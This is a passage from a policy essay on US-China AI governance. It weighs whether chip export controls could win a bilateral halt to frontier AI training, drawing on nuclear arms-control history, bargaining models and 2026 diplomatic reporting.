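The example simplifies the American decision by assuming that a cooperative United States always halts. But American officials would have their own doubts about China. If those doubts meant that a cooperative United States would halt only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of an American halt would start at 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, and China would race before seeing any controls.

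The rates at which each type of government imposes controls are also assumptions. In Kydd's model, states know that their rivals are watching, so a predatory United States might avoid controls to look cooperative. Restraint would then be less reassuring than the figure of 0.94 implies. The example also leaves out elections and disagreements within a government, although an administration that would keep a bargain may be replaced by one that won't.

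China might also prefer racing alone to a joint halt. If racing alone were worth 5 to China and a joint halt 4, no level of trust would persuade it to stop, even with the verification in the example. Inspectors would have to make cheating unprofitable by detecting it early enough for the other side to respond before the cheater gained much.

### Promises a stronger side can't keep

The example also assumes that a halt wouldn't change the balance of power. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that an expected change in that balance can prevent a bargain even if each side knows exactly what the other wants. A state that will be stronger next year can't credibly promise today not to use its new strength. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now because it fears the terms it would later have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect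 an attack. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

In an example of Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's. The weakening state would win a war with probability 0.5 today but only 0.2 from next year on. A war would cost it 1, and the winner would take everything from then on. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4, to the weakening state. If it waits, the best it can get is the whole prize this year and then 0.1 a year, just enough to keep it from fighting later. That is worth only 1.9, so it fights now. Yet a permanent even split would be worth 5 to each side, more than either could expect from fighting now. The weakening state would fight even if its chance of winning were going to fall only from 0.5 to 0.43.

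The same reasoning can lead a government to refuse an arms-control agreement, even though the alternative is not usually war. Refusal is most likely when the concession would itself make the rival more powerful. Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939 partly because it thought he would use them to press for more. Chinese officials could see limits on chipmaking research the same way, because if the halt later collapsed, China would be further behind than if it had refused. American officials could have a similar worry about selling chips to China, which might leave the agreement once it had them.

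The states in Fearon's model already understand each other's motives perfectly, so more trust in those motives wouldn't solve this problem. But Pauly treats the problem as less urgent than the fear of immediate punishment. A target may still make a deal if it expects relief now but isn't sure how long the relief will last.

Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give up or share some of its new strength. European powers that took territory sometimes did this by allowing their rivals compensating gains. Powell (2006) argues that the commitment problems Fearon described share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. His argument favours a phased agreement, in which neither country gains much from any single step.

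Superintelligence could produce a very large shift of this kind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building superintelligence. A halt would postpone that shift for as long as both countries kept to it.

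## What happened when nuclear negotiations mixed pressure with reassurance?

The United States has negotiated limits on nuclear technology several times with governments it was also threatening, outbuilding or sanctioning. Declassified records show what American officials intended and sometimes how the other side reacted. They don't settle whether pressure or reassurance produced the agreements, because most successful negotiations involved both.

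### The test ban of 1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The other two followed that autumn, and the three governments began to negotiate a permanent ban. The moratorium lasted until September 1961, when Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev broke it during a crisis over Berlin.

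The negotiators could not agree on inspections. Instruments can detect an explosion in the air from far away, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph. American officials therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the bargaining through declassified American documents. Washington first wanted about 20 inspections a year and later considered eight to ten sufficient, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Moscow usually offered three, but it withdrew the offer in late 1961 and offered two or three again at the end of 1962.

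Khrushchev feared what inspectors would find. He wrote in his memoirs that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He also suspected the West wanted to send spies, and he had some reason to, since President Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into Soviet society. Chinese officials might also worry about revealing weakness in a baseline declaration, which would show exactly how short of chips China is.

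Bad data made the negotiations harder. In January 1959 American scientists announced that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than experts from both sides had concluded the previous summer. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that Moscow would see this as a "breach of faith". The scientists had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that nobody discovered the mistake for several years.

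The pressure peaked in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy blockaded the island, but he also promised not to invade it and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles. In December he wrote to Kennedy that he would accept some inspections, according to the Arms Control Association, but the two sides kept arguing about how many.

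Kennedy offered reassurance in a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and promised not to be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Ten days after the speech the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

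McGuire, who argues for "maximum pressure" on China, says nuclear negotiations produced nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral fear of catastrophe, which he says Chinese leaders have never had. The treaty did follow the crisis, but the earlier moratorium had stopped the tests for almost three years without a brush with war. Russia Matters gives more weight to Kennedy's initiative and points out that, in the months after the treaty, both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material without negotiating them in detail. This resembles the exchange of small concessions that Osgood had proposed the year before. Kennedy's pledge gave up little, because the two countries had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 and he could withdraw it if anyone else resumed testing. But it was politically difficult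 at home, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted tests "in all environments" to preserve American superiority.

The crisis and the speech left the dispute over inspectors unresolved, and the treaty avoided it by allowing underground tests to continue. The United States had proposed such a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had refused it until the late spring of 1963. So fear and reassurance probably made him willing to sign, but only an agreement that each side could check from outside the other's territory. Underground testing then became routine, and the arms race continued. A halt to AI training would be harder to police from a distance, so American and Chinese negotiators would have to solve the inspection problem that the 1963 treaty avoided.

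### Did arms limits have to wait for parity?

In 1967 the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, which was catching up. President Johnson proposed that both countries freeze their arsenals and give up missile defences, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea when they met in Glassboro, New Jersey. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (Cooper, 2025) argues that Moscow had no interest in making a temporary disadvantage permanent. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had the larger arsenal and favoured a freeze, which President Reagan opposed because it would preserve the Soviet advantage.

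Cooper, a former Pentagon official, wants the United States to build more nuclear weapons to gain leverage over Russia and China. But the reversal over the freeze is good evidence for the narrower point that governments judge a proposed halt by the position it would leave them in. An American proposal to halt AI development today would put China in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1967.

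Moscow does not seem to have been simply waiting for parity. At Glassboro, Kosygin said that little could be done about arms while there was turmoil in Vietnam and the Middle East. In June 1968, however, he agreed to talks, according to the Office of the Historian, while the Vietnam War was still going on and the Soviet Union still had fewer long-range missiles than the United States. He proposed that negotiators start in Geneva on 30 September. Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not begin until November 1969, under President Nixon.

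The Soviet Union was willing to talk before it reached parity, but it didn't accept limits on its missiles until 1972, when it had about as many launchers as the United States. The 1963 test ban is a partial exception, since the Soviet Union signed it while behind, but that treaty left it free to improve its weapons through underground tests. A country that is behind may accept a limit that still lets it catch up, but a halt to frontier training would not allow that.

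The 1972 agreements also included the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country only two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each. Five years earlier, Soviet leaders had refused to limit missile defences at all. Cooper thinks American weapons programmes helped to change their minds. After Glassboro, the United States went ahead with its own defensive system, later called Safeguard. It also went ahead with missiles that could overwhelm Soviet defences by carrying several warheads, each aimed at a different target.

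Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts that Safeguard persuaded anyone. It survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie, and Soviet leaders probably knew how weak its support was. They may also have had doubts about the cost and feasibility of missile defence. Woolf finds it somewhat contradictory to call Safeguard both proof of American commitment and something to trade away, but a threat to build something unless the rival agrees involves both commitment and a willingness to trade. Woolf is right, though, that nobody can rerun the negotiations without Safeguard, and the evidence of its influence is circumstantial.

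American leaders saw arms control as a way to compete as well as cooperate. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at once in the ABM negotiations. Drawing on newly opened archives, the historian John Maurer argues that a central purpose of SALT for American leaders was to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was stronger.

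The United States led in missiles with several warheads, having deployed the first in 1970, and the 1972 agreements did not restrict them. The Soviet Union had its own about five years later, and by the 1980s American officials worried about how many warheads the heaviest Soviet missiles could carry. A Wilson Center paper calls Nixon's policy on these weapons a "mistake". Washington might be similarly tempted to leave its strongest areas of AI out of a halt.

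### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. West European governments, above all West Germany's, worried that an American president would not risk American cities to defend theirs. On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers made the "dual-track" decision. The United States would deploy 572 missiles able to hit Soviet territory (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles) in Western Europe from 1983. In the meantime, it would negotiate with Moscow about equal limits.

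Documents in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) show that the offer of talks was meant for allies as well as for Moscow. State Department officials wrote that the West German government needed arms control as "cover" for accepting the missiles. British diplomats feared that talks would become an excuse not to deploy them. Woolf notes that NATO also made clear it needed to modernise its missiles even if the Soviet Union limited the SS-20. Soviet officials could therefore conclude that new missiles would come whatever they did. Pauly blames this kind of doubt for many failed threats.

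In November 1981 Reagan made the promise much clearer. Under his "zero option", NATO would cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its comparable ones. Moscow refused to give up missiles it already had in exchange for missiles that did not yet exist.

Many Soviet officials saw the SS-20 as a better replacement for old missiles that had been aimed at Western Europe for years, not as a provocation. One general later admitted that they had not foreseen some of the consequences. NATO's response looked to them like an escalation. Burr cites evidence that some in Moscow saw NATO's decision as the "last drop", which left them feeling they had nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan later that month. This is close to Jervis's spiral, although the same general also boasted that the SS-20 could "hold all of Europe hostage", which Burr considers a retrospective exaggeration.

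NATO's planners had predicted that a deployment of this size would give Moscow "the necessary incentive" to negotiate seriously. Burr notes that they were wrong. The talks made little progress, and when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. It also abandoned the separate talks on long-range weapons.

The two governments agreed in January 1985 to start new talks. On 8 December 1987, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty closely resembled the zero option that Moscow had rejected six years earlier.

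Cooper interviewed American officials who had worked on the negotiations, and one called the missile deployments "absolutely essential". In this view, Moscow had hoped that protests in Western Europe would stop the missiles, and it began to negotiate seriously once the protests had failed. Woolf gives more credit to Gorbachev, who wanted to reform the Soviet Union and reduce the cost of the arms race. Cooper replies that Moscow had agreed to return to the talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power.

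Cooper is right about when Moscow returned to the talks, but Podvig finds in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, a study of Soviet documents, that it came back with much the same positions it had held in 1983. The large concessions came in 1986 and 1987, under Gorbachev. The American missiles probably mattered because they gave Gorbachev something to gain by giving up the SS-20s, but his predecessors had the same incentive and did not make the trade. According to War on the Rocks, American records from the period suggest that Reagan's ambition and the bureaucratic skill of Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, were also essential.

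Attitudes to inspection also changed. Khrushchev had haggled over three visits a year, but the INF Treaty later allowed inspectors into missile bases and storage sites and let each side station inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's factories. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that proposals for even more intrusive inspections came mostly from the Soviet side. A government's refusal to admit inspectors may therefore end when the politics behind it change, and China's position could change as well.

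The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in August 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. By then the two sides had gone 18 years without inspections that might have helped settle the dispute.

### Did "Star Wars" help?

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to develop defences that could shoot down Soviet missiles, which critics called "Star Wars". Cooper counts it as part of the American leverage, because Moscow feared that a breakthrough could cancel out its advantage in missiles. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, believes it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

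Drawing on Soviet documents, however, Podvig finds that Soviet leaders were seriously concerned about SDI but treated it mainly as an obstacle to reducing other weapons. If stopping SDI had been their main goal, they should have offered more concessions on missiles in exchange when the talks resumed, but they did not. A Soviet scientific commission concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet weapons designers were more enthusiastic, since SDI helped them win support for their own projects. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, but many of the projects in them had begun before Reagan's speech.

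At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI, his missile defence programme. The State Department's history *Milestones* says the INF talks stalled because Moscow demanded that the United States give up the programme. According to the National Security Archive (2007), Moscow "untied the package" in February 1987, agreeing to discuss the shorter-range missiles without first settling missile defence. The two countries signed the INF Treaty ten months later.

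SDI therefore probably delayed the treaty. As its supporters point out, Reagan got the treaty without bargaining SDI away. This shows that his firmness did not prevent an agreement, but it gives little reason to think that SDI caused one. Washington offered to give up the Pershing missiles in exchange for a specific concession, while Reagan wanted to keep SDI whatever Moscow did. The chip controls could resemble either, depending on whether an American government is prepared to lift them.

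Missile defence helped to undo START II, a treaty that Woolf calls an unambiguous example of US bargaining from strength. The United States and Russia signed it in January 1993, when Russia was poor and in disarray after the Soviet collapse. It would have eliminated Russia's most feared land-based missiles, but it never took effect. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences, and Russia renounced START II the next day.

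### Iran and the promise of relief

The Iran nuclear deal is a closer parallel to trading chips for an AI halt, because the United States offered to lift sanctions in return for a verified limit on a technology. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched further, a bomb. By 2013 American and European sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by more than half and shut its banks out of much of the world's financial system. Iran had meanwhile installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

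In June 2013, on the fiftieth anniversary of Kennedy's speech, the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* urged President Obama to make Iran a substantial unilateral offer and promise more if Iran reciprocated. Obama instead negotiated an exchange of small steps. Under an interim agreement that November, Iran stopped its most worrying enrichment and received limited relief from sanctions. Each side could then see whether the other kept its word before agreeing to anything larger.

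The full agreement followed in July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. The main sanctions ended in January 2016, after the agency confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps.

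Supporters of pressure can argue that Iran negotiated because sanctions hurt. Sceptics can reply that Iran built most of its centrifuges while sanctions were tightening, and that the talks succeeded only after Washington accepted that Iran would keep enriching some uranium. Both accounts are plausible, because sanctions gave Iran a reason to want a deal but had not persuaded it to give up enrichment altogether.

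The relief was less than Iran had expected. The United States kept other sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights, and many foreign banks stayed away for fear of breaking them. The promise of relief was also politically weak because Obama had not submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could easily revoke the agreement.

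President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. The United States then restored the sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year before it began to exceed them, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

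China was a party to the Iran nuclear deal, so its diplomats saw firsthand that Iran faced new demands even though inspectors had confirmed its compliance. They have good reason to doubt that an American promise of relief would outlast the president who made it, particularly since BIS can change the chip controls without asking Congress.

A Chinese negotiator might reasonably conclude that China should get much of its relief early, in a form that a later US president can't take back. Chips already in Chinese data centres would serve this purpose better than a promise to approve export licences. The negotiator might also conclude that China should keep the ability to resume development quickly, as Iran did. But the MIRI treaty would require a country to disable its large chip clusters before withdrawing, so China would give up that protection.

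### China's own record

China was first involved in arms control as a target. Kennedy wanted the 1963 test ban partly to isolate China, which had not yet tested a bomb. Burr and Montford show that his advisers considered an understanding with Moscow on military action if the Chinese programme continued, and that Kennedy told Harriman to sound Khrushchev out about it. Khrushchev did not respond. Beijing correctly saw the talks as directed against it, refused to sign the treaty and exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. It had carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980.

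China's attitude later softened. It announced a moratorium on nuclear testing after a test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. It had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China accepted a limit on a military technology while it was far behind. But it had kept testing for several years after the United States and Russia stopped, and it may have signed once it had the weapons designs it needed. By 2023, neither China nor the United States had ratified the treaty.

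China has refused to join the United States and Russia in talks to limit their nuclear arsenals. Woolf quotes President Trump's arms-control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, as saying in May 2020 that the United States knew how to spend an adversary "into oblivion", but China still refused to join. In 2023 a Chinese embassy spokesman explained that China's nuclear strength was "far from being on par" with that of the United States and Russia, according to Cooper. China had about 500 weapons in 2024, compared with about 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia.

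Cooper interprets this as a promise that China might talk after catching up, and concludes that the United States must first convince China that it can't win an arms race. This is hard to apply to AI because, in Cooper's own account, both sides have to believe that superiority is out of reach before they will settle for a balance. Tighter chip controls might convince China that it can't win, but they could also lead the US government to expect victory, which would give it less reason to stop.

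American and Chinese officials held a round of arms control talks in November 2023. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China would "hold off" on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). Lin also accused Washington of damaging mutual trust, according to *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024), a China Daily article carried by Asia News Network. He said that China remained ready to communicate on the basis of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation".

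Beijing was using the talks as leverage, much as Kosygin had tied arms control to Vietnam in 1967. Kosygin agreed to negotiate a year later without getting what he wanted in Vietnam, so such a link need not be permanent. But under a halt, inspectors would have to keep working during crises over Taiwan, and China has already suspended arms-control contacts over Taiwan.

McGuire writes that leading strategists in China's armed forces describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions in arms-control talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire does not name these strategists, and military writers don't necessarily speak for Xi. Lin's public language is far more conciliatory, as one would expect from a diplomat. Still, the claim is believable, because such a view fits what Kennedy hoped to do to China in 1963 and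 what Maurer says Nixon's officials were doing in SALT.

If McGuire is right, the INF Treaty is a poor model to offer Beijing. Americans remember it as a triumph, and Cooper uses it to show that pressure works. Chinese strategists could see that the Soviet Union destroyed twice as many missiles as the United States and collapsed four years after signing the treaty. The treaty did not cause the collapse, but an American negotiator citing it as a precedent might confirm Chinese suspicions that a halt was a way to defeat China.

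### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike nuclear missiles, AI chips have civilian customers, so companies in both countries have a stake in the controls. American exporters want to sell more chips whether or not China accepts limits on training. Washington may therefore relax the controls for commercial reasons, as it did when it allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, and have less to offer China later. Chinese companies need chips for products unrelated to frontier AI, and a punishment that affects all of them is harder to present as a narrow security measure.

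AI also has no equivalent of a warhead that inspectors can count to verify compliance. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch crews permanently destroy missiles. Inspectors can count chips, but owning a chip would not break a halt, and a cheat could quickly copy a finished model's weights and hide them on ordinary storage. A limit on chips would also restrict AI less as algorithms improved, whereas the ban on missiles was about as restrictive in 1997 as in 1987.

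Nuclear rivals could settle for a balance partly because, once each side could destroy the other, extra weapons added little. Many officials believe, however, that a lead in AI will remain useful and may even grow. The danger of AI is also more disputed. Governments knew in 1963 what a hydrogen bomb could do, but they still disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control.

Relief from chip controls would also differ from the relief offered in the nuclear negotiations, because China could use chips it received in exchange for a halt to break the agreement. When NATO gave up its missiles, the Soviet Union became safer but gained no new weapons. When the sanctions on Iran ended, Iran received money, which it could spend on many things.

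## Do the controls give Washington leverage for a halt?

Supporters of the controls argue that China will accept limits on AI only if it expects to lose the race without them. McGuire, who makes the fullest case for using the controls this way, considers three options. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that it kept its promises. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Soviet ones. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", closing every gap in the controls to make the American lead as large as possible, while holding talks only on AI safety. McGuire favours maximum pressure because the other options would mean gambling on China's goodwill or on a catastrophe.

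McGuire expects that if the gap became wide enough, Beijing would see American AI as a grave threat and welcome an agreement that put even modest limits on it. China would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American AI would expose any cheating and that Washington would retaliate. McGuire believes that China currently thinks it can catch up and fears no reprisal, and is therefore very unlikely to accept meaningful limits or keep to them.

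Some export-control specialists compare the controls to weapons, which a country gives up as part of an arms-control treaty and not before it. If Washington let China buy all the chips it wanted before a deal, China would be in a good position to race and would have no reason to stop. The United States has already lost goodwill by restricting chips since 2022, and easing the controls now would not win it back. A deal would need both leverage and trust, and critics say trust is what Washington lacks.

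The bargaining argument depends on Washington being willing to trade the controls. McGuire wants to keep them out of the talks altogether, so China's reward for signing would be limits on American AI rather than access to chips.

American officials say the pressure is already working. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to Senator Banks's office (2026). *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he said much the same during the Beijing summit in May. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, gives a first-hand account in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). Party advisers, heads of AI labs and security strategists in China complained to him about export controls,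 limits on rented chips and blacklists, in that order. Then they asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall thinks the Geneva talks of 2024 produced nothing because Washington had no leverage then.

This is evidence that the controls bother influential people in China, but it is weaker evidence of why they want to talk. Washington had imposed the controls and tightened them once before the Geneva meeting, so a lack of leverage is a poor explanation for the meeting's failure. Beall also credits Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability made the danger easier to believe in. McGuire writes that Beijing has long sought a dialogue on AI safety in the hope of gaining American technology through it. If so, the controls didn't produce China's willingness to talk.

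Neither McGuire nor Beall proposes a halt. Beall wants the United States to "accelerate" as hard as it can while the two governments cooperate on a few shared dangers. For the controls to produce a halt, they would have to hurt China, and Washington would have to want a halt and be willing to trade the controls for one. Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would then lift them.

### What relief would be worth to China

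The controls probably account for part of the four to eight months by which Chinese models trail American ones, and Washington could still make China's chip shortage much worse. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. It estimated that strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030 the advantage could range from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mainly on how many chips China can make. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at sevenfold in 2027 and fall to fivefold or threefold by 2030.

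But a shortage can hurt China without making relief worth much to it. Beijing has already turned down some of the relief on offer by limiting imports of Nvidia's H200. When President Trump approved H200 sales, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the Chinese government had signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei's products, with foreign chips filling the gaps. If Beijing is limiting purchases of a chip it can already import, it won't concede much for permission to buy more. It might concede more for Nvidia's newest chips, memory or lithography machines, but those are the exports American officials are least willing to allow.

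A halt would also reduce the value of the chips Washington offered in return, because China would be giving up its chance to use them to catch up. Chinese companies could still use them to serve customers and run finished models, but not to train a frontier model unless they cheated.

Chatham House doubts that chips give Washington much leverage. Smugglers already supply some of what Washington would be offering, better algorithms make up for some of the rest, and American policy changes too often for anyone to plan around it. Smuggling and better algorithms reduce what China would concede for relief, but not to nothing. The controls can be useful in a bargain as long as lifting them, along with whatever else China gains from a halt, outweighs what China gives up, even if they aren't a permanent chokepoint. The inconsistency of American policy is the more serious problem for a halt, because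 China would be relying on Washington to keep its side of the bargain for years.

### Does Washington want a halt?

The present administration does not seek a halt. On 8 September 2026, Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't. At an event held by the news site Breitbart and reported the same day, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the administration had "flatly rejected" requests from the AI industry to slow down.

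Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) understood this as opposition to guardrails, though taken literally it would be a halt. Around the same time, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent softened a little in October, when he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). By November he expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, which would not limit training.

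Bessent's statement about pausing gives the argument for leverage some support, because he presented Chinese refusal as the obstacle, and pressure might overcome it. He may well be right about China's position. Curi and Caputo reported that in the same month China's foreign ministry pushed back on American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". But Washington has made no public offer that would test China's position.

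China's chip shortage will probably be worst in 2027 and 2028, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Unless he changes his mind about a halt, the controls may give Washington less leverage by the time an American president wants one.

Rhodium Group describes another argument, which it associates with Anthropic and many hawks on technology policy. The argument is that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. On this view, the controls influence Washington by giving it a margin of safety that lets it be cautious. But a larger lead could just as easily persuade American officials that they are about to win.

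### How leverage can spoil a deal

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth 0, and an equal halt is worth 4. Racing also exposes both countries to a shared danger, which reduces the value of racing by *C* for each of them. Racing is therefore worth 10 times a country's chance of winning, minus *C*.

At even odds, racing is worth 5 − *C* to each country, so both prefer the halt once *C* exceeds 1. If chip controls raise the American chance of winning to 70 per cent, racing is worth only 3 − *C* to China, which then prefers the halt even when *C* is zero. But racing is now worth 7 − *C* to the United States, which prefers the halt only once *C* exceeds 3.

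| Shared danger *C* | Racing at even odds (each) | Racing with controls (US / China) | Equal halt at even odds? | Equal halt with controls? | Unequal halt with controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 / 2.5 | No | No | No |
| 2 | 3 | 5 / 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 3 / −1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When *C* is 2, both countries would agree to an equal halt without the controls. With them, China is more eager to agree, but the United States refuses because the controls have removed its reason to accept.

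The controls work better if Washington is more worried about AI than Beijing is. Suppose Washington puts the danger at 4 and Beijing puts it at 0.5, and a halt is worth 8 in total. Without controls, at even odds, China refuses an equal halt because racing is worth 4.5 to it and its half of the halt is worth 4. With controls, racing is worth 2.5 to China and 3 to the United States, so both accept. Washington could also win China's agreement without controls by offering it slightly more than 4.5 of the 8. The case for leverage therefore applies to a future in which the American government is alarmed about AI and the Chinese government is not. In 2026 the alarm has come mostly from American companies, not from the administration.

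### Would China accept unequal terms?

Supporters of pressure can reply that the benefits of a halt don't have to be shared equally. Whatever the odds, racing is worth 10 − 2*C* to the two countries together, and a halt is worth 8. If *C* is greater than 1, the halt is worth more in total, so some division of its benefits will leave both countries better off than racing, provided the benefits can be divided freely.

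For example, when *C* is 2 and the controls are in place, the United States needs more than 5 and China needs more than 1, so a split of 6 and 2 would satisfy both. In practice, the United States might keep far more chips than China or retain its restrictions on chipmaking machines. In this version of the example, the controls move most of the benefit to the American side but don't change whether a deal is possible.

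A Chinese government that cared only about these payoffs would accept 2, because racing would give it 1. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that the real government will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves China permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. They seem right about China, which has asked for equal standing in AI governance since at least 2023. When Beall mentioned the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." But if China insists on an equal halt, no deal is possible in the example when *C* is between 1 and 3 and the controls give the United States a 70 per cent chance of winning. The threat would have to persuade China to negotiate without convincing Washington that it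 could do better by racing.

The example assumes that an equal halt cancels the American advantage. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a moratorium that preserves it. In their model a pause removes the danger, but the leading country is still more likely to reach superintelligence first in the end. Each country must decide whether to join a pause or to race ahead while the other pauses, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. With their settings for a winner-takes-all contest and moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formula says that a country should join if

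*C* ≥ 3.52 × (its rival's chance of winning) − 1,

where *C* is now the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. At even odds, both countries join once *C* reaches 0.76. If the United States has a 70 per cent chance, it joins at 0.06, but China holds out until 1.46. At a *C* of 1.2, the United States would stop even if China kept racing, and China would keep racing.

The effect of the controls depends on what a halt does to the American lead. If a halt cancels the lead, pressure from the controls makes China more eager to stop and the United States more reluctant. If it preserves the lead, these effects reverse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds something similar in a model of a three-year pause with costly monitoring. If the two countries would share control equally after a race, the pause remains worthwhile for both for almost 19 months. If the leader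 would get 60 per cent, that falls to about three months, because the weaker country gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat.

Negotiators could seek a compromise that let the United States keep part of its lead. But the wider the lead grew, the harder it would be to find terms that both American and Chinese officials would accept.

### Would Washington trade the controls?

Washington has been willing to bargain with the controls, but for rare earths rather than limits on AI. The truce of 2025 suspended restrictions on both sides. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Christian Chung, a former American intelligence officer, argues that this was a bad trade because China can quietly build up its rare-earth controls during the suspension, while front companies multiply and chips leak to restricted users.

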